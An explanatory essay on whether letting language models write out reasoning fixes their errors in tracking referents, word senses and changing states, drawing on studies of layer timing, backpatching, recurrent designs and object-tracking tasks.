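# Can written reasoning repair language models' errors about who or what is being referred to?

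## What it takes to track a referent, and where a model can write

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting it piece by piece from the text that came before. To answer a question about a story or a conversation, a model has to track what each word refers to, where that thing is now, and who said what about it. Models usually manage this, but when they fail, they often give a fluent answer about the wrong person, place or speaker. One proposed repair is to let the model write out its reasoning before it answers, or write short notes while it is still working through the text. Whether this helps depends on what went wrong and on how information moves inside the model.

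### A conversation about a passport

Maya says, "The passport is in the desk and the tickets are in the drawer." Tom answers, "Moved it to the suitcase last night."

The *referent* of an expression is the person, object or event that it picks out in a given text. The referent of Tom's "it" is the passport. Grammar is enough to tell, because "it" is singular and "the tickets" is plural. A model that gets this wrong will answer that Tom moved the tickets. In *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) say that two expressions with the same referent *corefer*. *Coreference resolution* is the task of working out which expressions corefer. Software made errors in this task long before chatbots. Jurafsky and Martin cite a Spanish newspaper article about a female professor, in which a translation program supplied "he" where the Spanish sentence left out the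 pronoun. A related demand is *pronoun fidelity*, which means continuing to use the pronoun that the text has established for a person. If an earlier line had introduced Tom as "they", an answer with "he" would be wrong even though it picked out the right person.

*Binding* means linking two things that a text states together, such as the tickets and the drawer, so that a question about one can retrieve the other. A model can resolve "it" correctly and still answer that the tickets are in the desk, because it has mixed up the two pairs. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models give both members of a pair the same abstract tag and later look for the matching tag. When the researchers swapped the positions of two attributes inside the model, it still matched each attribute to its own entity. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025),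 in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models and found that they also use position. The positional signal works well for items near the beginning or end of a text but blurs in the middle, where the models have to rely on other signals.

*State tracking* means updating what is true of each thing as the text reports changes. If a model is asked where the passport is and answers "in the desk", it has retrieved Maya's pairing correctly but missed Tom's update. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between binding static facts and tracking facts that change.

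*Speaker attribution* means keeping track of who produced each utterance, including whether the model or the user wrote it. Tom dropped the word "I", so only the label on his utterance shows who moved the passport. A model can correctly identify what moved and where it went, but still name Maya as the person who moved it.

The tickets are also a *distractor* for any question about the passport. A distractor is an added object, person or stretch of text that is irrelevant to the question but can mislead the model.

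### What a later word cannot read

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes every token through the same stack of *layers*, or successive processing stages. After each layer, a token has a representation, which is a long list of numbers. Attention lets a token's representation take in information from earlier tokens only. If "passport" comes before "suitcase" in a sentence, the representation of "passport" cannot include information from "suitcase".

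A less obvious restriction is that each layer can read earlier tokens only as the layer directly below represented them. The model computes h(t, l), the representation of token number t after layer l, from h(1, l−1), …, h(t, l−1). Layer 5 at "suitcase" can therefore read what layer 4 produced at "it", but not what layer 20 produced there, even though "it" comes earlier in the sentence. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, described this as a waste, since the higher-level representations of earlier tokens already exist. They built a variant in which the lowest layer at each new token does read them, but the change never became part of the standard design.

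Suppose a model with 40 layers needs 20 of them to work out that Tom's "it" means the passport. At "suitcase", layers 1 to 20 can't use that result. If the model links the suitcase to its contents at layer 12, it must do so before identifying "it" as the passport. *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) traces one family of errors to this kind of bad timing.

Repeated changes make tracking harder. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, write state tracking as s_t = f(s_{t−1}, x_t), where the new state is a function of the old state and the new input. If a model carries this out literally, each update has to happen at least one layer above the last, because only a higher layer can read the earlier result. If Maya and Tom move the passport back and forth enough times, the model runs out of layers.

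Mozer and colleagues accept that models can often avoid following the chain step by step. To find the passport, a model can retrieve the last sentence that moved it, without keeping a running record. Other chains can be worked out by combining pairs. To decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, a model can combine neighbouring digits in the first layer, neighbouring pairs in the second, and so on, so 1,024 digits take ten layers. Mozer and colleagues add that proofs that shallow solutions exist for a whole class of such problems do not show that training will find them.

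Some language models can reliably track objects in simple stories. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) used short narratives with up to four objects and four locations, and asked for an object's final location in a single word. Two models from 2024, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, stayed near 100% accuracy at every level of complexity without writing any reasoning. People, who had 40 seconds to read each story, fell from 87.2% on the simplest stories to 65.0% on those with three objects. The limit on depth therefore doesn't cause errors on every text, and the case for written reasoning has to rest on the errors that remain.

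### Prefill and generation

A model processes the prompt, meaning the text it receives, before it generates any token of its reply. During this phase, called *prefill*, it chooses no words. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) describes how each attention layer stores, for every prompt token, the vectors that later tokens will need. *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the model can process the prompt tokens in parallel, either all at once or in chunks, because they are all available from the start.

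A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token it picks becomes its next input (*On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems*, 2025).

This loop gets round the limit on depth because each generated token re-enters the model at the first layer. If the deep layers have identified the passport as the referent and the model writes "passport", that conclusion is available from the first layer onward when the model processes later tokens. Each written token also adds another pass through all the layers. Tang and colleagues cite several studies which found that written reasoning eases the limit on layers by spreading computation over the length of the text.

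However, only what the model writes returns to the first layer. As *Supervised Chain of Thought* (2024) points out, a token is a discrete choice and holds only part of the representation behind it. If the model writes "It went into the suitcase", it passes on the place but leaves "it" ambiguous. Writing "The passport went into the suitcase" resolves the ambiguity, but if the model wrongly writes "The tickets went into the suitcase", it passes on the error just as easily.

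During ordinary prefill the model writes nothing, so none of this help is available while it processes Maya's and Tom's words. To add notes during prefill, the system has to stop after some sentence, let the model generate a note, insert the note into the text and resume. The system can then no longer process the whole prompt in parallel, because the model cannot process the rest until the note exists.

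In a *prefilled response*, a developer supplies the opening words of the model's reply, such as "The passport is now in", and the model continues from there. Despite the name, this involves no interrupted reading. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it to users of the company's older models. Claude 4.6 and later models reject it with an error, according to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's current documentation. Prefilled responses are relevant to speaker attribution because they put words in the model's turn that the model did not write.

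### Where a trace can stand

A *reasoning trace* is text that a model writes before its answer and can read while writing the answer. Most traces come after the whole prompt. In 2021, Nye and colleagues introduced the "scratchpad", training models to write out intermediate steps before a result. In 2022, Wei and colleagues presented *chain-of-thought prompting*, which means asking a model, by instruction or example, to write out steps before answering.

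*Reasoning models* are trained to write a trace before answering, and they now do so by default. In most of Anthropic's current models, thinking is on unless the developer turns it off, and in Claude Fable 5.2 the developer cannot turn it off. The model already has the question when it writes the trace, so if the question is about the tickets, it can ignore the passport. But it has also already processed the whole conversation without writing any notes, so the trace has to correct any mistakes the model made while reading.

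A model can also write a trace inside the prompt, as a *note*, which is a short piece of text it inserts while it is still reading. *Learning to Reason and Memorize with Self-Notes* (Lanchantin, Toshniwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method that uses such notes. After Tom's sentence, the model might insert "The passport is in the suitcase" and then process the rest of the prompt with that line in its context. If the question comes last, though, the model has to guess what will be worth noting.

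In a longer exchange, the trace from one reply can also remain in the model's context when the next message arrives. A model that uses tools, such as a search engine or a code editor, can write between one tool's result and its next action. The company that runs the service decides whether to keep old traces. Anthropic keeps traces from earlier turns on its newer models and removes them on older ones. An example in OpenAI's *Reasoning models* shows the visible text carrying over from turn to turn while the reasoning is discarded, but GPT-5.6, a later OpenAI model, can reuse earlier reasoning. If Maya's next message is "Is it still there?", a model that named the suitcase only in a discarded trace has to work out the location again.

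### What a repair has to achieve

For writing to repair an error of reference, four conditions have to hold.

1. The error is of a kind that writing can address. A conclusion that arrives too deep in the stack qualifies, and so does a chain of changes too long for the layers available. A text that leaves the matter open does not. Had Maya mentioned one ticket, Tom's "it" could mean either object, and no amount of reasoning would show which.
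2. The trace names the right referent. A trace that takes "it" to mean the tickets turns a possible slip into a stated premise.
3. The answer depends on the trace. *Dependence* is the property that changing the trace would change the answer: replace "suitcase" with "wardrobe" in the trace, and the answer should follow. (*Faithfulness*, the degree to which a trace truly reports what produced the answer, is a separate property.) Anthropic returns at most a summary of Claude's trace and does not allow edits to it, so outsiders cannot run this test on the trace itself.
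4. The gain exceeds the new errors and the cost. A model that would have answered correctly in one word can talk itself into a mistake, and every token of the trace takes time and money.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and the company bills the reasoning trace as output. A thousand tokens of prompt therefore cost 0.8 cents, and a thousand tokens of reasoning cost 4 cents. The number of memory reads grows faster than the length of the text, because generating each new token requires reading the stored vectors of every token before it. By the formula of Li and colleagues, generating T tokens after a prompt of S tokens takes TS + T(T−1)/2 reads. With a 100-token prompt, a one-token answer takes 100 reads, and adding a 200-token trace before the answer raises the total to 40,200.

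Mozer and colleagues also object to written reasoning on principle. People settle what a word means automatically and then stick to it without spelling it out, and they call it "a cop out" for a model to have to write such things down. They prefer recurrent designs, which pass conclusions from deep layers back to shallow ones without producing text. They concede that written reasoning carries state forward, and that a fully recurrent model is slow to train because it cannot process a whole text in parallel. Much of the appeal of written reasoning is that it needs no new architecture.

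## The two senses of "bank": an error of processing order

A user tells a chatbot that Fred is going fishing and drives to the bank. In its first reply, the chatbot correctly refers to a river bank. In its next reply, it says Fred is likely to find an ATM there. Lepori and colleagues got an exchange of this form from Google's Gemini in September 2024.

Fred's bank was beside a river throughout the story, but the model swapped it for the kind that holds money. It hadn't missed an update, because nothing in the story changed between the two replies. Lepori and colleagues call this kind of mistake a contextualization error, meaning that the model failed to use the relevant context to interpret a word.

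The exchange is a reason to doubt that writing will repair such errors. In a number-guessing game, a model can fail because it never wrote down the secret number. Here the model had written "river bank" one message earlier and still got the next reply wrong, so having the right text in the context was not enough to prevent the error.

### A race between two processes

In engineering, a race condition is a fault in a system that runs two operations in parallel but needs them to finish in a particular order. Lepori and colleagues propose that transformers have this fault. One of their test prompts is "I am holding a fishing rod. I see a bank," followed by a question about whether the bank is a geographical feature.

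To answer, the model has to use the fishing rod to identify the riverside sense at "bank", then use that sense when it processes the words of the question. The second step needs the result of the first, but the model works on both at once, layer by layer, and each layer can read earlier words only as the layer below represented them.

Suppose that "bank" takes on the riverside sense at layer 8 and the question reads it at layer 12. The answer will be right. Now suppose that some irrelevant sentences slow the first job down, so that "bank" settles only at layer 16. At layer 12 the question reads an unsettled word, which may still lean towards money. The model does reach the right sense four layers later, but too late to affect the answer. (These layer numbers are only illustrative.)

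The hypothesis makes two claims that researchers can test separately. The first is that information reaches the question only during a limited window of layers, and that later processing at "bank" does not affect the answer. The second is that wrong answers come from words whose meaning the model had not settled before the window closed.

### Distractors and the closing window

Lepori and colleagues wrote three sets of yes/no questions:

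- **Ambiguous words.** The set covers 20 words, including "bank", "seal" and "spring", and a cue sentence points to one sense of each. It has 120 question pairs.
- **Changed facts.** The prompt announces that a country has just renamed its capital, for instance from Cairo to Beirut, and then asks about the capital's name. This set has 741 pairs.
- **Gender.** The prompt mentions that a soldier, say, is somebody's grandmother, and then asks whether the soldier is a man or a woman. The set covers 40 professions and has 240 pairs.

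These sizes are for each number of distractors and each position of the cue among them. A pair consists of two questions with opposite answers, such as whether the bank is a geographical feature and whether it is a financial institution. The model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so always answering "yes" scores zero and random guessing scores 25%.

The researchers padded the prompts with zero to five distractor sentences drawn at random from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Their main model was Gemma-2-9b-it, Google's open model with nine billion parameters. It did almost perfectly without distractors, but its accuracy fell sharply on all three sets as they added more. With the cue in certain positions, three distractors lowered accuracy to 50% on ambiguous words, and one lowered it to 49% on renamed capitals. Gender was harder to disrupt. The researchers looked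 for the condition closest to 50% in each set, and the closest for gender was 85%. Even the longest prompts were only 100 or 200 tokens, so the errors weren't caused by long documents. However, Lepori and colleagues designed these artificial prompts to put the model under stress, so the error rates are a poor guide to ordinary conversation.

To find the window, they first measured attention from the words of the question to the ambiguous word, which was strongest in the middle layers. They then took the last token's representation at each layer and converted it into scores for "yes" and "no", as if that layer were the final one. Up to about layer 20, the scores looked much the same whether the model went on to answer correctly or incorrectly, but after that they diverged.

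The strongest evidence came from interfering with the model. Accuracy fell when the researchers blocked all attention to the cue, five layers at a time, and rose when they blocked attention to the distractors. Both interventions affected accuracy only in roughly the first half of the layers, so the window closes at about layer 20 in this model. In a smaller Gemma model with 26 layers, it closed at about layer 10.

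They also tracked how the model interpreted the ambiguous word across its layers. They copied the word's representation from a given layer into a separate prompt that asked the model to describe it. For "spring" in the sense of a water source, the copy from the bottom of the model produced a description of the Spring Framework, a piece of software. The copy from layer 6 produced the season, and the copy from layer 8 produced water flowing out of the ground. Distractors delayed this process, as the hypothesis predicts. However, in some of the questions that the model got wrong, no layer produced the right sense, so timing can't explain those errors.

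### Backpatching

If the right sense arrives too late, moving it to an earlier layer should help. This technique comes from *Hopping Too Late* by Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), a study of questions that take two steps of recall. They suspected that models often finish the first step so late that too few layers remain for the second.

Lepori and colleagues applied this *backpatching* to their own questions. They ran the model once and saved the representation of "bank" from a higher layer. Then they ran it again on the same prompt and inserted the saved representation at a lower layer, early enough for the model to use it in processing the question. Accuracy rose on all three sets, by more than 30 percentage points on ambiguous words.

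The gain could also come from extra computation, since a representation that goes back to layer 6 passes through layers 7, 8, 9 and so on a second time. To check, the researchers tried *frozen backpatching*, in which they held the representation fixed at every layer from the insertion point up to the layer it came from. The model then does no further work on "bank" in those layers, and the only change is that other words can read the finished version sooner. The gains were about the same, which points to order as the cause. The exception was insertion at layers 2 and 4, where ordinary backpatching beat the frozen version, so extra processing does seem to help a little there.

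The 30-point figure shows what an ideal choice of layers could achieve. For each question pair, the researchers tried many combinations of layers and counted a success if any of them produced two right answers. No single combination came close to that gain across the whole set. Luck is a poor explanation for the gain, because a control that added random noise, also with many attempts per pair, improved accuracy only slightly. But a working system would have no way of making the ideal choice, and Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that their interventions require knowing in advance which word to patch and which layers to use. They found similar effects of distractors, blocked attention and backpatching in Llama-2-13b-chat, a model from Meta.

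### Would writing the sense down do the same?

Written tokens go back in at the bottom layer, so writing "this is a river bank" should in principle have the same effect as backpatching, without anyone having to choose layers.

Backpatching replaces the representation of "bank" itself, whereas writing leaves the original word as it was and adds a second mention, so later words can draw on either. In the Fred example, the model may have gone wrong in its second reply because it relied on the user's "bank" and made little use of its own "river bank". Timing also matters, because the first reply came before the question of an ATM arose. A reasoning trace would come afterwards and could directly address whether river banks have ATMs.

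All of this is inference. Lepori and colleagues did not test written reasoning, and many of their prompts told the model to answer succinctly.

Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), in *WiC is Not WSD*, came close to such a test, using the same 20 ambiguous words. They gave six open models a sentence and asked them to choose the right sense from a list. When the models explained their reasoning before answering, average accuracy rose from 86.3% to 92.7%. Most of the gain came from weaker models. Mistral 7B rose from 68.8% to 89.2%, while Llama 3 70B rose only from 96.6% to 97.0%. But the task had no distractors, and Zhou and colleagues did not examine when each layer settled on a sense. The result shows that writing out their reasoning helps models choose a sense, but not that it does so by correcting the order of processing.

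They also asked models whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. In one version, the model named the sense in each sentence separately, and a simple program compared the two choices. This raised Mistral 7B's score from 61.5% to 82.3%, but Llama 3 70B's fell from about 95% to 93.5%. When the senses were similar, explaining before answering made the models slightly worse on average. The models tended to find differences that people would ignore, such as that between a sporting or social "club" and a "club" that is an administrative decision-making body.

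*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest test of the timing explanation. It studied models that take images as well as text. To say which country the Perito Moreno Glacier is in from a photograph, such a model must first recognise the glacier and then recall that it is in Argentina. In some models, recognition happens only in the middle or later layers, after the early layers that help to recall facts. These models identify the glacier too late for those early layers to use the answer, which is the same problem as with "bank".

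Venhoff and colleagues compared each model's answers about pictures with the answers of a text-only model that received the name instead. They left out pictures that the model failed to identify. Of 14 models, 11 did worse with pictures. The researchers then repeated the test with chain-of-thought prompting. They had measured the timing of recognition in five of the models, with these results:

| Model | When it recognises the picture | Accuracy with picture: direct, then with reasoning | Accuracy with name: direct, then with reasoning |
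|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Late | 19%, 18% | 30%, 35% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Late | 28%, 37% | 44%, 45% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | Late | 23%, 28% | 41%, 46% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Early | 40%, 46% | 40%, 41% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Early | 28%, 43% | 30%, 35% |

Venhoff and colleagues take the results as support for the timing explanation, because reasoning usually helped the 14 models more with pictures than with names. Pixtral-12B, for example, rose from 36% to 48% with pictures and overtook its text-only counterpart.

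The five models in the table fit that explanation less well. If writing helped mainly by bringing late results back to the bottom layers, the models that recognise pictures late should have gained most. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which recognises them early, gained most, and LLaVA-1.5-7B, which recognises them late, gained nothing. The researchers attribute this to LLaVA-1.5-7B's messier answers when it reasons, so poor reasoning may be hiding a real benefit, but five models are too few to tell whether it is. Backpatching also did badly, recovering 13% of the lost accuracy in the three LLaVA models, compared with 16% for inserting representations from the text-only model at random positions.

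Writing might also help for a reason unrelated to processing order. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) studies models that learned two facts separately, such as that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. The models could often combine such facts only in writing. The paper's explanation, offered as speculative, is that a representation suited to producing the name "Hay" may be unsuited to looking up facts about Hay. Writing the name turns it into an ordinary input. On this account, a model could have enough layers left to look up the second fact and still need to write the name first. If writing fixes an error, that is therefore only weak evidence that processing order caused it.

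### The case for recurrence

Mozer, who helped propose the race conditions hypothesis, also criticizes written reasoning. Formal results confirm that writing gets around the limit on depth, but Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu argue that it wastes computation and space in the context. They find it reasonable to talk through a calculus problem, but odd to need constant reminders of how two characters in a novel are related.

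Lepori and colleagues had already suggested recurrence from deep layers to shallow ones, the remedy that the three prefer. Several groups built models with this recurrence in 2026.

The design closest to backpatching is Recirculation, another 2026 proposal from Mozer and co-authors. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Write Back the Δ*, describe it as mixing a deep representation into a shallower one:

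new z_d = β·z_d + α·z_s

Here z_d is the representation at the shallow layer d, z_s is the representation at the deeper layer s after scaling to the same size, and α and β set the proportions. In one Gemma model, layer 11 feeds layer 4, with α = 0.25 and β = 0.9. The same two layers are used for every word, so nobody has to know in advance which word will cause trouble. In tests by Ye and colleagues on four models, the method lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 3.5% to 3.8%. Feeding back only what the layers in between had added, z_s − z_d, lowered it by 5.1% to 7.8%. A small add-on, trained to choose which layers to connect, raised accuracy by 4.7 points on questions that require combining several pieces of evidence. These are modest gains on general tests, and they don't show how often the method would prevent a mistake like the one about Fred.

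Because a written token can carry so little information, the model in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) feeds its whole top-layer representation back in along with each token it generates. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each choice conveys at most about 17 bits, while the representation behind it is a long list of numbers. The feedback adds less than 1% to the computation per token. A one-billion-parameter version often wrote shorter reasoning, though the effect weakened after the researchers trained it to follow instructions. By default, the feedback starts only when the model begins its reply, so it can't help the model interpret an ambiguous word while reading the prompt, unless the system processes the prompt a second time.

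Recurrence works best on tasks that require one update after another. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models track five items through a long series of swaps. On sequences eight times as long as those in training, their recurrent model reached 97% accuracy, while a standard transformer stayed under 1%. The gains depended on feedback at every token. When the researchers updated the feedback only every four tokens so that more of the work could run in parallel, accuracy on sequences of 64 swaps fell from 100% to 20%.

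That loss of parallel processing is a major reason recurrence has not caught on. Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues (2026), in *The Recurrent Transformer*, note that recurrent models have been unstable to train and inefficient on modern chips. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *T^2MLR*, kept training parallel by approximating the recurrence, but their usual setup required 16 passes through the recurrent layers per training example. Once trained, their model needed at most about 8% more computation per token. Recurrence doesn't remove the limit on length either. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) reports that accuracy still approached chance on much longer sequences.

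The complaint that written reasoning is slow has some support. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) timed both approaches on the same hardware. Writing a 96-token scratchpad took about 2.28 seconds, while two recurrent versions took 0.03 to 0.49 seconds, depending on how many steps the problem needed. The comparison is somewhat unfair to writing, because the scratchpad model took as long on easy problems as on hard ones. Even the systems that answered without a scratchpad took 0.77 and 0.90 seconds.

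Mozer and colleagues acknowledge that newer models make the "bank" error less often, and that a transformer can often manage by looking back at the text. To decide whether Fred will find an ATM, a model doesn't strictly need to settle on a sense of "bank", because it can use the word "fishing" directly. This may partly explain why Gemma did so well until the researchers added distractors.

Written reasoning also has an advantage unrelated to speed, since people can read it. *PAR* (2026), which describes a way of training recurrent models, concedes that reasoning without written steps is less transparent. Its method partly makes up for this, because researchers can decode each round of computation into an intermediate answer. An ordinary trace lets anyone see whether the model took "bank" to mean the riverside. In Fred's case, however, the words "river bank" were written out, and the next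 reply still sent him to an ATM.

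## Objects moved between boxes: a running record of changes

Most texts report changes, and a model that has understood every word can still give an out-of-date answer. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, test for this with seven boxes. Each prompt lists what the boxes hold, then describes up to twelve operations that put objects into a box, remove them, or move them to another box. The prompt ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains", and the model has to name everything in that box and nothing else.

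This table works through an example from Tang and colleagues, who use a reworded version of the task:

| Box | At the start | After putting the watch into Box 1 | After removing the jar from Box 2 | After moving the apple from Box 0 to Box 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | apple | apple | apple | empty |
| 1 | peach | peach, watch | peach, watch | peach, watch, apple |
| 2 | clock, jar | clock, jar | clock | clock |
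| 3 | television | television | television | television |
| 4 | brain | brain | brain | brain |
| 5 | book | book | book | book |
| 6 | pin | pin | pin | pin |

### Two ways to find out what is in Box 1

The solver can keep a written record and update it after each operation. After the first operation, it writes "Box 1: peach, watch". After the second, it writes "Box 2: clock". The third operation changes two boxes, so the solver writes two lines, "Box 0: empty" and "Box 1: peach, watch, apple". It can then answer the question by reading the latest line for Box 1, and could answer a question about any other box just as easily.

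The other way is to wait for the question and then gather every phrase that mentions Box 1. The peach started there, the watch went in, the apple came over from Box 0, and nothing left. This takes less work because the solver can ignore the clock and the jar. But the solver still has to track the order of the phrases. If the peach had been removed and later put back, the two phrases would conflict, and the solver would have to go by the later one.

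Kim and Schuster wanted a task that a model couldn't pass by using shortcuts. In an earlier study with seven beakers of coloured liquid, researchers could read the correct contents of about 75% of the beakers from a model's internal representations. Kim and Schuster found that 62.7% of the beaker states in that data were the same as at the start. Many of the rest were empty, which a model could infer from the instruction to drain the beaker alone. Only 12.4% of cases required combining the starting contents with later changes, and the success rate in those cases was 3.1%.

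On the box task, OpenAI's GPT-3 mostly repeated the starting contents. A GPT-3.5 model did better, but it got little more than a quarter of boxes right after seven operations had affected them. Kim and Schuster suspected that training on program code explained the improvement, and *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) tested that idea on open models using the same task. Later models still lose accuracy as the number of changes grows. Tang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B two solved examples, then asked for the contents of a box. It was right 91.3% of the time after one operation on that box and 57.3% after seven.

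### What models do

Tang and colleagues found that language models gather the relevant information at the end of the prompt. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a model's internal representations. The main probes used the representation of the last word before the answer. One set predicted where every object was, and its accuracy on objects mentioned in the prompt stayed below 0.3, compared with about 0.12 for guessing. Another set predicted only whether each object was in the box named in the question, and its accuracy was close to 0.9, compared with 0.5 for guessing. These figures are for CodeLlama-13B, and Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

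The model might have stored its record elsewhere, so the researchers also probed the box numbers inside the operation phrases. In CodeLlama, those probes found only 29% of the objects actually in the box, and only 13% of the objects they predicted were there. Another possibility was that the model applies the operations layer by layer once it reaches the question. If so, the box's earlier contents should have appeared in lower layers than its final contents, but they didn't.

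These results don't rule out a running record, because a probe can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form. But the way the models handle removals is evidence against one. When a model reads that somebody removes the jar from Box 2, it marks the jar with what Tang and colleagues call a "remove tag", which later makes the model less likely to say "jar". Probes could detect the tag at both the word "jar" and the box number. Erasing it at "jar" made the model list the jar again, while erasing it at the box number had no effect. The tag that affects the model's answer therefore marks the jar as removed without specifying the box.

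This does no harm in the original task, because no two boxes ever hold the same kind of object. Tang and colleagues predicted three situations in which it would do harm and wrote 300 prompts for each. They counted how often the model wrongly left the object out, then erased the tag in those failed cases and counted how often the model included the object.

| Situation | Wrongly left out: CodeLlama-13B, Llama-3.1-70B | Recovered by erasing the tag: CodeLlama-13B, Llama-3.1-70B |
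|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from a box that has none, and asks about a box that has one | 84%, 49% | 66%, 59% |
| Two boxes hold a pill, and the text removes one of the pills | 56%, 27% | 73%, 74% |
| The text removes a peach and then puts it into another box | 62%, 1% | 24%, 50% |

The hat is a slightly unfair test, since a careful reader might decide that the author wrote the wrong box by mistake. The two-pill case is ordinary, and the larger model still failed on it more than a quarter of the time. The larger model almost never failed on the peach, so its 50% recovery rate there is based on about three prompts. Erasing the tag did little for CodeLlama on the peach, probably because it also has to work out that the peach went back in after it came out. The recovery rates are for the best single layer, and someone has to identify the word that carries the tag, so the fix is more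 a test of the explanation than a usable repair.

A written record could plausibly prevent these errors, because a line such as "Box 3: hat", written after the removal, gives the model a recent statement to copy. Tang and colleagues suggest a different reason. The signal at the box number weakens as more operations follow, and written steps would shorten the distance over which it has to last. But they could erase that signal without any effect, so it is unclear why preserving it would help.

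They didn't test written steps. The closest they came was a prompt whose examples listed the final contents of all seven boxes instead of one, but not the changes that led to them. With this prompt, CodeLlama's accuracy after two operations rose from 12.3% to 37.6%. Llama-3.1-70B gained much less, and did slightly worse after seven operations. Kim and Schuster had also found that GPT models did better when they listed every box.

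### The formal case for writing

Gathering works well on the boxes partly because each operation names the object it affects. In a puzzle from *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), the operations name only places. Five places, A to E, hold an apple, a banana, a cat, a dog and a hat, and the solver is told to swap A and E, then B and C, and so on. A search for "apple" finds only the first line, so to follow the apple, the solver has to know where the previous swap left it.

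Kim and Schuster added an operation to the box task that moves the contents of one box to another without naming them. They trained a small model, T5, on the task, and it became almost perfect on the plain version. It did slightly worse with the new operation, and nearly all its mistakes were on questions that depended on an unnamed object. In *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024), the moves never name the objects and only half the boxes are in use, so each object changes place more often.

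A model that follows a long chain of swaps one by one, such as Maya and Tom repeatedly moving the passport, runs out of layers. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) summarises the theory. In 2023, Merrill and Sabharwal proved an upper limit on the kinds of problem a transformer can solve in a single pass, which is why problems that can't be split into parallel parts are hard for transformers. In 2024, Zhiyuan Li and colleagues argued that the limit lifts if the model may write as many intermediate tokens as it needs, because it can use its own text as memory. The model can then follow a thousand swaps by writing a thousand lines, applying one swap to the previous line each time. Each step takes a small, constant number of layers.

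A model can also get round the limit without writing, by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, the same shortcut that works for strings of zeros and ones. This works because two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement. For example, swapping A with B and then B with C moves the contents of A to C, those of B to A, and those of C to B. The model can work this out without knowing what any of the places hold, so it can combine all the pairs at the same time. For n swaps this takes about log₂ n rounds, so the number of layers needed grows very slowly with the length of the text. Drożdż and Heilbron cite a 2025 study by Belinda Li and colleagues that found parallel methods of this kind in transformers trained specifically on rearrangements.

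So the theory gives a reason to keep a written record only when the updates depend on one another and the chain is too long for the model's layers. A proof that some transformer could keep an accurate record doesn't show that a trained model will, just as training may not find a shallow solution. Rezaee and colleagues add that these studies leave open what models learn from ordinary text.

Language models can lose count of a long row of identical letters, even though in theory a model allowed to write out its working should be able to count a row of any length. Dai and Fan (2026) tested 205 models on this task in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*. Wherever they could locate a breaking point, exact counting failed abruptly, at a median of 50 items and at 627 for the best model. They also compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning used a median of 224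 times as many tokens, but the median change in how far the models could count was zero.

In the same study, reasoning extended the tracking of objects severalfold. Dai and Fan attribute the difference to whether a written value can be tied to something identifiable. The line "Box 1: peach, watch" is tied to Box 1 and to a particular operation, but the note "37 so far" refers to a letter the model can't find again in a row of identical letters. On this account, the box task is close to ideal for written reasoning.

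### With and without a trace

Neither Kim and Schuster nor Tang and colleagues compared answers with and without a written trace, so measurements of its effect have to come from similar tasks.

In a test by Rezaee and colleagues, one person holds an apple, one holds a banana and one holds nothing, and they make up to ten swaps. The models either answered directly or were instructed to include their reasoning. Guessing would be right about a third of the time.

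| Model | After 1 swap: direct, with reasoning | After 5 swaps: direct, with reasoning | After 10 swaps: direct, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62%, 84% | 31%, 35% | 38%, 36% |
| Mixtral | 66%, 78% | 37%, 43% | 42%, 38% |
| Llama 3 8B | 50%, 66% | 28%, 36% | 36%, 34% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100%, 100% | 32%, 82% | 24%, 62% |
| GPT-4o | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

Each figure is based on about 50 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. The gain for Llama 3 70B is far too large to be due to chance. The three weaker models gained after one swap, but nearly all of that gain was gone by ten swaps. Rezaee and colleagues read the responses and found that the struggling models failed to update the situation coherently after a swap, so their records were wrong.

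GPT-4o wrote out steps whether or not it was asked to. The length of its responses rose with the number of swaps almost as closely without the instruction (a correlation of 0.85) as with it (0.91). Its "direct" column therefore doesn't test answering without written steps, and can't show that GPT-4o didn't need them. The paper is from November 2025, but its models date from 2024 or earlier.

In a second task, people press switches that turn the lights in certain rooms on or off. After ten presses, Llama 3 70B was right 68% of the time without reasoning and 98% with it. A switch always sets a light to the same state, so the model needs only the last press that affected the room. That suits gathering, which may be why the model did better here than on the swaps.

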